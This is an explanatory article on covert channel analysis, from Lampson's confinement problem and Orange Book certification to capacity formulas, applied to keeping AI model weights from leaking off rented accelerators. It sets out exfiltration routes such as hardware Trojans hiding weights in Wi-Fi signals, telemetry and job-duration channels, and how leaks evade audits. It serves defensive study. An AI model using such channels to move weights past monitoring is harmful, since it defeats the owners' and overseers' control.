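# Covert channel analysis as a certification standard for AI accelerators: keeping model weights from leaking

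## What is the confinement problem, and what does it look like for an AI accelerator?

Covert channel analysis is a method in computer security for finding unintended paths through which a system can leak information. For each path, an analyst measures how many bits per second it can carry and decides whether to close, slow or monitor it. The method grew out of worries about shared computers in the 1970s, and the United States government later required it for the machines it rated most secure. It could also be applied to AI accelerators, which are chips designed to train or run AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). In that case, the secret to protect is the model's weights.

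Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Training a leading model takes months of engineering and a computing budget in the millions of dollars or more (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026), while a thief can reuse the weights, train them further or sell access to them at almost no extra cost. A 2024 report for the RAND Corporation by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Covert channel analysis deals only with the narrow case where the machine that is supposed to hold the weights passes them on.

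### Lampson's customer and service

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper describes two programs, a customer and a service. The customer calls the service and gives it data to work on. Someone else owns the service, and the customer has no particular reason to trust it. A tax calculator bought from a stranger is an example.

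Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not given it. But the service might still do its job badly, or do it well and secretly send the customer's input to the service's owner. A customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Likewise, a skilled intruder can copy model weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek observes in its coverage of the RAND report, so the owner may never learn of the theft.

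Lampson defined the confinement problem as the task of running an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its user's data to anyone else. He required a solution to work for any program, including one written to escape. It did not have to let every program finish its work, so a program that misbehaved might get stuck.

To illustrate the difficulty, he listed possible leaks, numbered from zero to six. The first few are simple. A service with its own memory can store the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls. A service can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends, or send it in a message to a program the owner is running.

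The bill is a less obvious channel. The service's owner has to see a copy, so the service can encode data in the amounts charged. Lampson estimated that a strict format would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more work. If the owner pays for the computing time, the amount of time used also carries information.

File locks can also leak data. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. Suppose the service can read, but not write, a file that its owner can write. By opening the file or leaving it closed, the service controls whether the owner's attempt to open it for writing succeeds, which sends the owner one bit without changing the file's contents. If they use two more files to signal when each is ready, they can pass a stream of bits of any length.

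In the last leak, the service alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Other users' work adds noise, but Lampson argued that a suitable code would still get the message through, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect was not zero. Engineers met this problem in practice on Multics, an early time-sharing system. On Multicians, a site about the system's history, Van Vleck recalls a colleague demonstrating how to signal through page faults, the pauses while a computer fetches memory from disk. He concluded that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel, because one program can send a message by changing how long another waits.

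### Three classes of channel, and how the words changed

Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything kept by the supervisor (roughly, today's operating system kernel) that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as files and locks. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is meant to produce, such as the bill, in which it can encode extra information. Covert channels, in his usage, are things that nobody intended for communication at all, and his one example was the load on the system.

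Later writers broadened the term "covert channel". The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for makers and evaluators of secure computers, uses the official American definition, which covers any channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Under this definition, storage and timing channels are two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, one process writes a stored value, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. The file lock is one example, and a disk is another. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a highly classified process that either fills a disk or leaves room on it, and a process with no clearance that detects which by requesting space. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, such as the processor, and another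 measures the change in response time.

The National Computer Security Center acknowledges that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels, and keeps the distinction only to match the official criteria. Others had already criticized it. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review, cites Wray's argument that a single channel can have aspects of both. The labels are still useful for sorting suspected channels, but a channel labeled as storage may also have a timing aspect.

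The reference to a policy is more important, because whether a path is covert depends on what the rules forbid. A signal from one user to another is a breach if the policy forbids all contact between them, but it may be allowed if the first user is permitted to write to the second. The policy must also bind programs. If a program may release its user's files at its own discretion, a malicious one will just send them, and there is little point in studying its timing. For weights, the policy is easy to state: the model's answers may leave the machine, the weights may not, and no code running there has the authority to make an exception.

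### The rules of confinement

Lampson first required that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. He thought this was easy to arrange in most systems of the day, since a procedure qualifies if it has no lasting variables of its own and no access to shared ones.

Given that, total isolation is enough to guarantee confinement, which means the program makes no calls on any other program. This is hard to achieve because even asking the supervisor to open a file counts as a call, and the lock example shows how that request can leak information. The supervisor also intervenes without any request from the program, whenever it moves memory to and from disk or divides time between users. Crowell and colleagues point out that a totally isolated program would deliver no output and need no processor, storage or network.

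Lampson therefore relaxed the rule to let a confined program call others, provided that any program it calls is either trusted or confined too. This is the rule of transitivity. Confinement is a condition imposed on a program while it runs, so the programs it calls can run under the same condition. If all of them do, nothing escapes. The supervisor cannot be confined because it serves everyone, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program do so.

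Confinement now depends on the supervisor, which must know every channel and block each one. Lampson admitted that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range of channels he had been able to think of, and he treated them as complete for the sake of argument.

Steven Lipner proposed, as one way to seal storage channels, a rule that gives each new file the highest classification its creator has read so far. Saltzer (1975) soon pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that the rule can itself introduce a channel.

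Lampson had remedies for channels already on the list. He considered storage channels fairly straightforward. In the lock example, the supervisor can make a private copy of the file for the confined reader as soon as someone else tries to write to it, so the writer never learns that anyone was reading. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed a rule called masking, under which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. A customer would therefore write its own bill. Lampson noted that industrial purchasing works this way, since the buyer computes the price from the seller's published terms and sends an order, which the seller may refuse. The customer can also mask the load on the machine by specifying in advance what pattern of use outsiders will see. The supervisor must then hold the program to that pattern, slowing it down or making pointless disk requests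 to fill the gaps, a requirement Lampson called enforcement.

Enforcing confinement can substantially reduce a system's performance. Lampson briefly mentioned a less demanding option for customers who will accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels and leave them open. The official evaluation classes of the 1980s adopted this idea and required evaluators to see measured channel rates. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner concluded in 1975 that a system could close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the remaining ones would reduce performance unreasonably and might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. For timing channels, he proposed giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity,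 though he recognized that users could still measure time with a real clock.

### The same roles on an accelerator

For a deployed model, Lampson's customer can be understood as the owner of the weights. Jain and colleagues write that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run models on rented accelerators in other companies' datacentres, so they control the software but give up physical control of the machines. The service is the chip, its firmware (the built-in code that starts and manages it) and whatever program runs on it.

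Several parties could play the role Lampson gave to the service's owner. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, name the company that designs the device, the foundry that manufactures it, and an outsider who pays either of them. Jain and colleagues add another tenant of the same cloud, someone else with a GPU on the same high-speed links, and anyone who can attach a probe to the server. The cloud operator belongs on the list too. In Lampson's 1973 account, one party both supplied the untrusted program and collected the data. With accelerators, different parties can do these two jobs. For example, a foundry could plant the sender and a neighbouring tenant could listen to it.

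On an AI accelerator, metering and telemetry take the place of the bill. An operator needs to know how many hours a chip has worked, and will usually want its temperature, power draw and error counts too. Each figure is a legitimate output that could also carry a few extra bits, and these figures arrive continually, unlike a monthly invoice. The model's answers are also a legitimate channel, and a much larger one. To mask the small channels, a weight owner would fix each job's duration and meter readings in advance, regardless of the data.

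Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls is hard to apply to an AI accelerator. Serving software copies the weights into the accelerator's memory at startup, and the chip reads them again for every answer. Jain and colleagues describe that memory as a stable, read-only store which may serve millions of requests without changing. The rule can still work if the whole rental counts as a single call and the chip is wiped at the end. But the weights then stay in one known place throughout the rental, and a leak too slow to matter in a short job has weeks or months to run.

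Lampson's account is hardest to apply to an accelerator when it comes to the supervisor, the one component he needed the customer to be able to trust. He assumed that the machine underneath did what its designers said. The closest equivalent on a modern accelerator is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shut the cloud operator out of a running job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and how the links to and between the GPUs carry encrypted traffic. The hardware also produces a signed report of its own state, called an attestation, which the customer can check before relying on the hardware. The GPU restricts who may read the weights in its own memory but, as Jain and colleagues explain, stores them unencrypted because decrypting them for every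 calculation would slow it too much.

Trust has therefore moved from the operator to the chip makers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for renting computers from strangers that requires no trust in infrastructure providers or their machines' operating systems. The paper explicitly assumes that the protections built by Intel and NVIDIA work correctly, and it excludes any side-channel leakage beyond what the vendors document.

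Outsiders probably cannot fully check that assumption. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to reconstruct how NVIDIA's version works on its H100 chip. Most of the firmware is closed, so they intercepted traffic between the drivers and the chip and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. They could not determine which of two internal processors signs the attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They thought this made no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable if the boundary can be trusted. But the report is signed with a key that traces back to an identity burned into the chip during manufacture, so a foundry that had added a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to the circuit) could still ship a chip that attests correctly.

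The National Computer Security Center's older practice was to exclude channels that only administrators could exploit through trusted software. It reasoned that administrators must be trusted anyway and have easier ways to disclose secrets. This exemption makes sense for a government department with cleared staff, but on rented hardware it would cover some of the parties a weight owner has most reason to worry about.

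### Covert channels, side channels and break-ins

Weights can also be stolen in ways that have nothing to do with confinement. In an ordinary break-in, the attacker gets into the system and takes the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a case in which an intruder has taken over the server that runs a model and can read the unencrypted weights. The intruder must send them out over the server's network because nobody is on site to carry a drive away, and the difficulty is the amount of data. Such attacks are still a danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. While that is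 true, a state may have little need for a method as laborious as a covert channel.

In a side channel, equipment leaks information through its physical behaviour or timing, and an attacker can measure it without an accomplice inside the machine. The classic example, which Crowell and colleagues recount, is Kocher's discovery that the time a computer takes to perform certain cryptographic operations reveals the secrets it is processing. Researchers have tried similar attacks on accelerators by measuring power consumption and electromagnetic radiation.

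A covert channel has a sender inside the system. Barbaza and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which the designer or manufacturer of a wireless device plants a hardware Trojan in it. The Trojan reads the weights from memory and hides them in slight changes to the device's legitimate Wi-Fi signals. A receiver within range collects them while the device works normally, so the attacker doesn't need to hold the device or query the model. The researchers' prototype had no room for an accelerator and took its weights from outside.

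A laboratory can measure what a chip leaks unintentionally through its physical behavior. But if the chip contains a deliberate sender, that sender can time its transmissions, repeat them and add error correction, so a low reading taken while it is inactive does not set an upper limit on what the chip could leak.

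## What did certification require of a covert channel analysis?

Lampson doubted that any search for channels could be provably complete, but the United States government still had to buy computers for classified work, so someone had to decide when a search was thorough enough. The National Computer Security Center wrote the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, widely known as the Orange Book, for this purpose. It came out in August 1983. In December 1985 the Department of Defense adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, and a directive required its use throughout the department.

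The criteria sort systems into four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), and split some of these into numbered classes. Covert channel analysis is first required at class B2, where the developer must search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each by measurement or engineering estimate. Class B3 extends the search to timing channels. Class A1 adds no new security functions, but the developer must use formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) in the analysis. Even at A1, the developer may use informal techniques to find timing channels and may leave a known channel in the finished system if they can justify it.

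The criteria give few instructions for finding covert channels. The Center's 1993 guide, written mainly by the computer scientist Virgil Gligor, provides more. It divides the work into identifying channels, determining their maximum rates, handling them under a stated policy, and producing evidence that the policy covers them all. Much of the guide is advice, since a system had to meet only the criteria to comply.

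### What analysts looked for, and where

An analysis starts from the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Ordinary programs can act on it only through a fixed set of operations, such as opening a file or starting a process. A covert channel needs a variable inside the trusted computing base, an operation that lets the sender change the variable, and an operation that lets the receiver observe it. The National Computer Security Center defines the main goal of identification as finding every such combination. A secondary goal is to find the places in the code where a developer could later insert a delay, noise or an audit record.

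Sensible design choices can create these combinations. Unix, for example, refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. Suppose an uncleared user owns a directory's parent, but the directory belongs to a higher security level. A program at that higher level can put a file in the directory or leave it empty. When the uncleared user tries to delete the directory, success or failure reveals which the program did, leaking one bit. Multics allowed users to delete directories that still had contents, so it did not have this channel. Unix could not adopt the Multics rule without breaking programs that depend on the refusal.

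Analysts could choose which documents to search for covert channels. Every finished product has reference manuals, but they don't describe the system's internals and may come too late to change the design. A top-level specification is available while the design can still change, and it describes what each operation does. Developers of B2 and B3 systems could write it in ordinary English, but A1 required a formal language, which software tools could process. Source code reveals the most, but analysing it takes a lot of skilled labour.

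Relying on a specification is risky because the finished system may contain code that the specification omits. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center knew of only one significant attempt to match a working system's code to its specification, made on SCOMP, a secure computer from Honeywell. The matching was thorough but informal, and it showed that a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the formal specification. This code handled performance monitoring, auditing and debugging, which the designers considered irrelevant to security, but its variables could still provide storage channels. An AI accelerator's telemetry and debugging firmware does similar jobs, so an analyst would have the same reason to include it.

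### Following information through a program

A proof that a system enforces its access rules does not rule out covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalls that early in his career he had just proved that an experimental operating system kernel satisfied the standard model of access control. Its designer then explained that a highly classified program could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The access control model could not represent such a signal.

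Information-flow analysis covers variables like the quota as well as files. The analyst traces the information flow in each statement of a specification or program. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. Conditional statements also create less obvious flows. In "if v = k then w := b else w := c", information flows from v to w, because someone who sees the new value of w may be able to tell whether v equaled k.

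The analyst then turns each flow into a formula by applying a rule such as "if information flows from x to y, the security level of y must be at least as high as that of x". For the first statement above, the formula is level(a) ≥ level(b). The formulas along a path through the program combine into a longer one, which the analyst runs through a theorem prover, a program that constructs mathematical proofs. If the prover can't prove the formula, a person has to check whether the flow can really occur and whether anyone could use it to send a message.

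Software can do most of this work, one operation at a time. It finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it examines, but it also raises many false alarms. The National Computer Security Center reports that the SCOMP analysis produced 68 formulas that the tool could not prove, and that only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows as illegal in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

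Many false alarms involve variables that have no fixed security level. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, one operation both sets and reads a field of a message queue. The field's level depends on which process is using the queue, so a flow tool cannot prove that the flow is legal. But the code checks the process's permissions before setting the field and again before reading it, and these checks block every illegal flow.

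Tsai and others avoided this problem by studying the meaning of the code first and applying the security rules only once they knew each variable's level. Their method also shows where to put delays and audit records. Applying it to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Gligor and a colleague then built a tool to separate legal flows from illegal ones automatically, but people still had to decide which of the remaining flows a real program could exploit. The Center did not consider this step labour-intensive, because a system typically has far fewer potential channels than flows. Gligor, the guide's main author, had also helped to design Secure Xenix, so much of the guide's evidence about source code comes from his own projects.

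### Building a shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer proposed a method in 1983 that does not require a security level for every internal variable. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation and a column for each variable that operations can observe or change. An R means the operation reads the variable, and an M means the operation modifies it.

The table below is an invented example for a rented accelerator. A customer's program runs a job, the firmware writes the job's duration into a usage record, and the cloud operator requests a report.

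| Operation | Weights | Job duration | Usage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run job | R | M | |
| Record usage | (R) | R | M |
| Request report | (R) | (R) | R |

The entries without brackets come from the description of each operation. The analyst then adds the bracketed entries by taking the transitive closure, which means adding indirect reads until there are no more to add. An operation reads a variable indirectly if it can read a second variable that another operation sets based on the first. Here, "Request report" indirectly reads the job duration because it reads the usage record, which the firmware sets from that duration. The program can choose the duration after reading the weights, so both later operations also read the weights indirectly. An honest program's running time might reveal nothing about the weights, but the analyst has to allow for a malicious program that decides when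 to stop.

The analyst then looks for columns that contain both an R and an M. A column is suspicious if one process can write the variable and another can read it without being entitled to the writer's information. In the example, nothing modifies the weights, so a program cannot signal by changing them. It can change the job duration, and the operator can learn the result from the report. The National Computer Security Center gives Kemmerer's four labels for such cases:

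- L: a legal channel already exists between the two processes.
- N: the reader cannot gain useful information.
- S: the sender and receiver are the same process.
- P: a potential covert channel exists.

An analyst protecting weights would have to apply the label L carefully. Under a military policy, if one program may send messages to another, a hidden path in the same direction gives away nothing that the first program could not have sent openly. A cloud operator, however, may be entitled to a usage figure but not to the weights. Even if the usage report is permitted, other paths to the operator could still leak weights, and the report itself can carry extra bits. The policy for an accelerator would need to specify what information each permitted path may carry. Under such a policy, the job duration in the example gets a P.

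A P requires further work, because some potential channels have no practical use. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from Secure Xenix, where a receiver can normally detect a signal by checking whether the system's table of open files has room for another entry. Starting a new process alters this table, but only by raising the count of processes that share an existing entry, so it cannot send that signal. Other operations work as signals only under certain conditions, such as creating a file, which uses up one of the system's free file records only if the file does not already exist. To show that a channel is real, the analyst has to find a sequence of steps that would work on the running system.

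Kemmerer's method works on English descriptions, formal specifications, source code and hardware. In principle it covers timing channels too, but it gives no particular help in finding them. Because it does not use security levels, it avoids a major source of false illegal flows, but it can list potential channels that flow analysis would have eliminated automatically. Analysts cannot use it to prove one operation secure in isolation, so new features are harder to check. Millen writes that people preferred it to the flow tools because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he does not recommend using it that way.

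A study by the National Computer Security Center supports his caution. The Center compared a matrix for three Secure Xenix file-system variables, drawn from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations the manuals did connect with these variables, more than half of the R and M entries came only from the source code. Three variables are weak evidence about the size of the gap elsewhere, but an outside analyst of a modern GPU would face the same difficulty, since most of the firmware is closed.

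### Proving noninterference

The two methods above look for suspicious flows. A developer can instead try to prove a property called noninterference, defined by Goguen and Meseguer (1982). Their approach treats the trusted computing base as an abstract machine. Each request from a process is an input. It may change the machine's internal state, and it produces an output that only the requesting process receives.

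Take two processes, X and Y, and let w be any sequence of inputs that starts from the machine's initial state and ends with an input from Y. Let Y(w) be the output that Y receives from that last input. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

This means that Y would receive the same output if X had never made a request.

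For example, suppose a disk has one free block. X takes the block, and then Y asks for one and is refused. If X's request is deleted from the sequence, Y's request succeeds. The two outputs differ, so X can signal to Y by taking the block or leaving it. If the designer gives each process a fixed share of the disk, X's request no longer affects Y's answer.

The definition has to cover the entire sequence because a machine could store an input from X and reveal it to Y much later. Checking every possible sequence would be impractical, but in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proved the unwinding theorem, which allows an analyst to check one step at a time. Two states are equivalent for Y if the same input from Y produces the same output in both, and if any input takes them to states that are again equivalent for Y. By the theorem, X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X leaves the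 machine in a state that is equivalent, for Y, to the state before it. On the shared disk, "one block free" and "no blocks free" are not equivalent for Y, and X can move the machine from one to the other.

To apply the theorem, the analyst can give each state variable a security level and treat any variable above Y's level as invisible to Y. The National Computer Security Center lists three properties that the analyst must then prove. First, everything Y receives depends only on variables visible to Y. Second, an input from a higher-level process does not change those variables. Third, no input allows invisible variables to affect visible ones.

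This method avoids false illegal flows, and analysts can apply it to one operation at a time. But it needs a formal specification or possibly source code, so the Center could recommend it for B2 and B3 systems but not require it. Doing the proofs by hand might be impractical for a large system, and in 1993 no automated tools existed for systems of significant size. The method suits isolated trusted processes better than kernels with many shared variables, though analysts did use it to find covert channels in a secure kernel called LOCK. Millen says its success depends on choosing a suitable description of what each process can see, and that a poor choice brings back the false illegal flows.

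An AI accelerator could not satisfy noninterference for all of its outputs, because the model's answers depend on the weights and have to leave the machine. An analyst could still require it for every other output, so that the usage report, the error counts and another tenant's results would be the same whatever weights the chip holds. The abstract machine would also need to treat response times as outputs, since otherwise a proof could succeed while a timing channel remained.

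### Measuring, handling and auditing

After identifying a channel, the developer had to find its maximum rate. The National Computer Security Center told developers to assume that the channel had no noise, that no other programs were running on the machine, and that the sender and receiver lost no time synchronizing. These assumptions favour the attacker, so they give an upper limit. In Unix, about ten to forty operations could change or observe a typical channel variable, and the developer had to use the fastest ones that would work in a real attack.

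The measurements also had to be repeatable. The time needed to switch between processes was hard to measure, so the Center suggested repeating the test many times, perhaps a hundred thousand, and taking the smallest value. Developers had to record the speed of the components, the configuration, the memory and cache sizes, and how they had initialized the system, because even a different amount of memory could change the result.

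A developer could eliminate a channel, reduce its rate or discourage its use by auditing. The choice depended partly on the measured rate, for which the criteria suggested numerical limits. Redesign could not eliminate some channels. The Center calls a channel fundamental if it appears in every operating system that enforces the policy, however the system is implemented. Channels that result from sharing a processor, memory or a bus are fundamental, but the Unix directory channel is not, because a different rule for deleting directories would remove it.

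The criteria required the system to be able to audit the events involved in a leak through a storage channel. They did not require anyone to turn auditing on, and the Center admits that this limits auditing's value as a deterrent. An audit record should identify the variable, the sender and the receiver, but the record formats then in use had no field for the variable. One operation could both change and observe a variable, and several channels could share an operation. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell a leak from normal work, or a sender from a receiver.

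Even with a complete record, an auditor usually could not tell what had leaked, because the sender could encrypt the data first. The auditor could confidently dismiss only unbroken strings of zeros or ones as noise. Timing channels were harder to audit because they use normal activity, such as memory access. Recording all of it would slow the system and produce a huge amount of unusable data. Logging memory reads on an AI accelerator would have the same problem.

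### Testing and documentation

The National Computer Security Center accepted an engineering estimate of a channel's original rate. Once the developer had added a delay or noise, however, the Center required measurements to show whether the change worked. Tests could also confirm that a potential channel was real.

The developer then had to document each storage channel, listing its variable and the operations that could change or observe it. The documentation also had to include the rate calculations, the events that auditors could monitor, and the tradeoffs of restricting the channels. If auditing could not detect the use of a storage channel, the developer had to state that channel's rate. Developers of B3 systems had to document timing channels too.

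The documentation allowed someone else to check the search. The National Computer Security Center would not accept an undocumented method that evaluators could not repeat on test cases they chose themselves. An independent team using the same method on the same material should get the same results. Repeating the analysis is a useful test of whether the developer was careful, but two teams working from the same incomplete specification could get the same results and both miss a channel.

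### What the rules left out

The guide excluded channels that only administrators could exploit through trusted software, an exemption that suits a rented accelerator poorly. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that a complete analysis should consider the hardware architecture, because programs can signal through processor instructions and registers. Yet the criteria did not require B2 developers to search source code or hardware specifications for storage channels. At B3, developers had to consider components that could act as independent clocks, such as processors and input/output controllers, but they did not have to search the circuits themselves.

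By 1993 analysts had put significant effort into specifications but had done little practical work on code or hardware. None of the existing tools could discover how a program might exploit a timing channel. Their proofs also covered only the text they examined, so finding no covert channels in a specification did not guarantee that the implementation had none. A hardware Trojan would be an extreme case, because its designer would deliberately leave it out of the specification.

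The criteria also judged channels one at a time. Programs can combine channels, either using them in turn to reduce synchronization or running them in parallel. The simplest estimate of the total rate for parallel channels is the sum of their rates. The National Computer Security Center advised developers to consider such combinations, but acknowledged that the criteria neither required nor recommended this. A system could therefore pass with many channels that were each slow enough to tolerate.

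This omission matters more on machines with many processors. The Center noted that on some multiprocessor systems an application could schedule a group of senders and a group of receivers to run at the same time. Analysing each channel separately would then not be enough to find the maximum rate. A large AI model often runs across many accelerators, which gives a malicious program a similar opportunity that an evaluator could miss by certifying each chip separately.

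### What became of the regime

Few systems seem to have gone through the full procedure. The guide appeared ten years after the criteria, and most of its practical results on finding channels come from SCOMP, Secure Xenix and LOCK. Millen, who contributed to the guide's material on identification and rates, writes that developers used the information-flow tools only a few times. The tools analysed formal specifications instead of code, and he jokes that no real programmer liked writing them. International standards eventually replaced the American criteria.

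Millen gives no single reason for the decline, but his account suggests several difficulties. The limits on channel rates were only guidelines, and officials kept expanding and revising them. Hardware channels turned out to be much faster than expected when the guidelines were written, and almost impossible to avoid. Two researchers proposed a system for sharing data between security levels with no covert channels, but nobody built it. Millen suspected that potential sponsors preferred to go on believing that such a system was impossible.

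He also considered whether the threat was real. An attacker had to plant a malicious program, which then had to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly. A cooperating program had to run at the same time at a lower security level, and both had to avoid triggering an alarm. Researchers could demonstrate such attacks, but for years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had used one. At a workshop, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, finally answered "Yes". Morris was in a position to know, but his answer didn't indicate how often this had happened or how much had leaked.

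Some of these obstacles are smaller on an AI accelerator, where a malicious circuit can read the weights without searching through files and can leak them throughout the rental. But a model's weights are far larger than the passwords and encryption keys that a slow channel could steal from an older computer.

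## How fast must a leak be to matter for model weights?

The time a secret takes to leak is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate in bits per second. A model's owner knows the size of its weights, but someone has to work out the rate. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide gave developers two ways to do this, one simple and one exact.

### Two ways to estimate a rate

The guide applies both methods to a channel in Secure Xenix, which has a fixed-size inode table where each file in use takes one entry. A sending process can take the last free entry by opening a file, or free an entry by closing a file. The receiving process then tries to open a file. It reads a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and closes the file after a success.

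On an IBM PS/2, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching from one process to the other took 3. Every bit needs two switches. The total time depends on the bit and on how the previous bit left the table:

| Table beforehand | Bit | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver fails to open a file | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens and closes one | 18.4 ms |
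| Not full | 0 | Receiver opens and closes a file | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver fails to open one | 30 ms |

The simple method is a formula that Tsai and Gligor published in 1988:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here b is the number of bits in each signal, normally 1. Tr is the average time to read the variable and prepare for the next bit, Ts is the average time to set it, and Tcs is the time for one switch between processes. For the inode table, the three times are 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds, so each bit takes 21.15 milliseconds and the rate is 47.28 bits per second. This is the same as averaging the four times in the table, which is correct only if the sender uses zeros and ones equally often.

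A clever sender would not do that. Switching the table from free to full takes 30 milliseconds, so a code that does it less often carries more information per second. Millen's method, from 1989, finds the rate under the best possible code. It counts N(t), the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send. Choosing one message out of N(t) conveys log2 N(t) bits, so the capacity of the channel is

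C = lim (log2 N(t)) / t, as t goes to infinity.

To count the messages, the analyst sorts them by their first bit. Let F(t) be the number of messages of length t that start with the table full, and G(t) the number that start with a free entry. The times above give

F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = G(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30).

For long messages, both counts grow in proportion to x^t for some number x. Substituting this into the two equations and combining them leaves

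(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4.

The largest solution is about 1.0336. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.0476 bits per millisecond, which gives the guide's answer of 47.63 bits per second. (The guide prints x as 1.003356346, evidently a misprint, since that value would give fewer than 5 bits per second.)

The two answers are close because three of the four times are nearly equal. They differ more for the Unix directory channel, where a failed deletion took about 3 seconds on the same machine and a successful one took 0.18 seconds. The simple formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide's capacity of 0.512 bits per second must be wrong, because a capacity is a maximum and the simple code already exceeds it. The base-2 logarithm of the guide's value of x gives 0.744 bits per second, 30% more than the simple formula.

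This gap affects certification because designers often slow a channel by delaying only the failure response, which rarely affects honest users. The delay makes the times unequal, and the simple formula may then understate how fast the channel can still leak. The National Computer Security Center preferred Millen's method for this reason, and because it requires the analyst to write down a realistic sequence of steps for using the channel.

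### Why a maximum ignores noise

Both methods leave out noise, as the guide told developers to do. Tsai and Gligor calculated that interference from other programs on a busy system could cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%. But this protection lasts only while those programs are running.

In Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), a small example shows how much depends on the other users. A machine has one switch, which is either 0 or 1, and any user can flip it. One user tries to send a message to another, who looks at the switch from time to time. Let q be the probability that everyone else has flipped it an even number of times between looks. The capacity, in bits per look, is

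C = 1 + q log2 q + (1 − q) log2 (1 − q).

If the receiver knows what the others did, q is 1 or 0 and each look yields a full bit. If odd and even are equally likely, the capacity is zero. If the receiver can guess correctly nine times in ten, the capacity is about half a bit per look. The machine is identical in all three cases, so an analyst who counts on noise is assuming that the receiver can't predict what the others do. That assumption would be hard to defend on a rented accelerator, because the cloud operator decides which jobs share the hardware and could keep the others away.

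### The old limits

The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed any channel above 100 bits per second as high, and channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most applications. It also recommended that systems be able, wherever possible, to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Based on these thresholds, the 1993 guide advised eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible, reducing the rest to 1 bit per second or less, auditing those still above 0.1, and ignoring any channel at or below 0.1.

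The figure of 100 bits per second came from the speed of computer terminals, because it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device printed it. This makes some sense for written documents, since 100 bits per second is about 12 characters a second, and a 3,000-character page would leak in four minutes.

The lower limits, 0.1 and 1 bit per second, had even less justification. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that no specific policy supported them. It said only that closing channels can slow a system down and that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments, which more or less restates the limit. By 1993 it was already describing the terminals used to justify the 100-bit-per-second limit as old.

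The Center also argued that nobody could set a sensible limit without knowing what the system would be used for, and gave two examples. The first is a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image in roughly 200 seconds and 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center considered this threat negligible, expected an audit to notice such a long leak, and would have let a channel that fast go unaudited.

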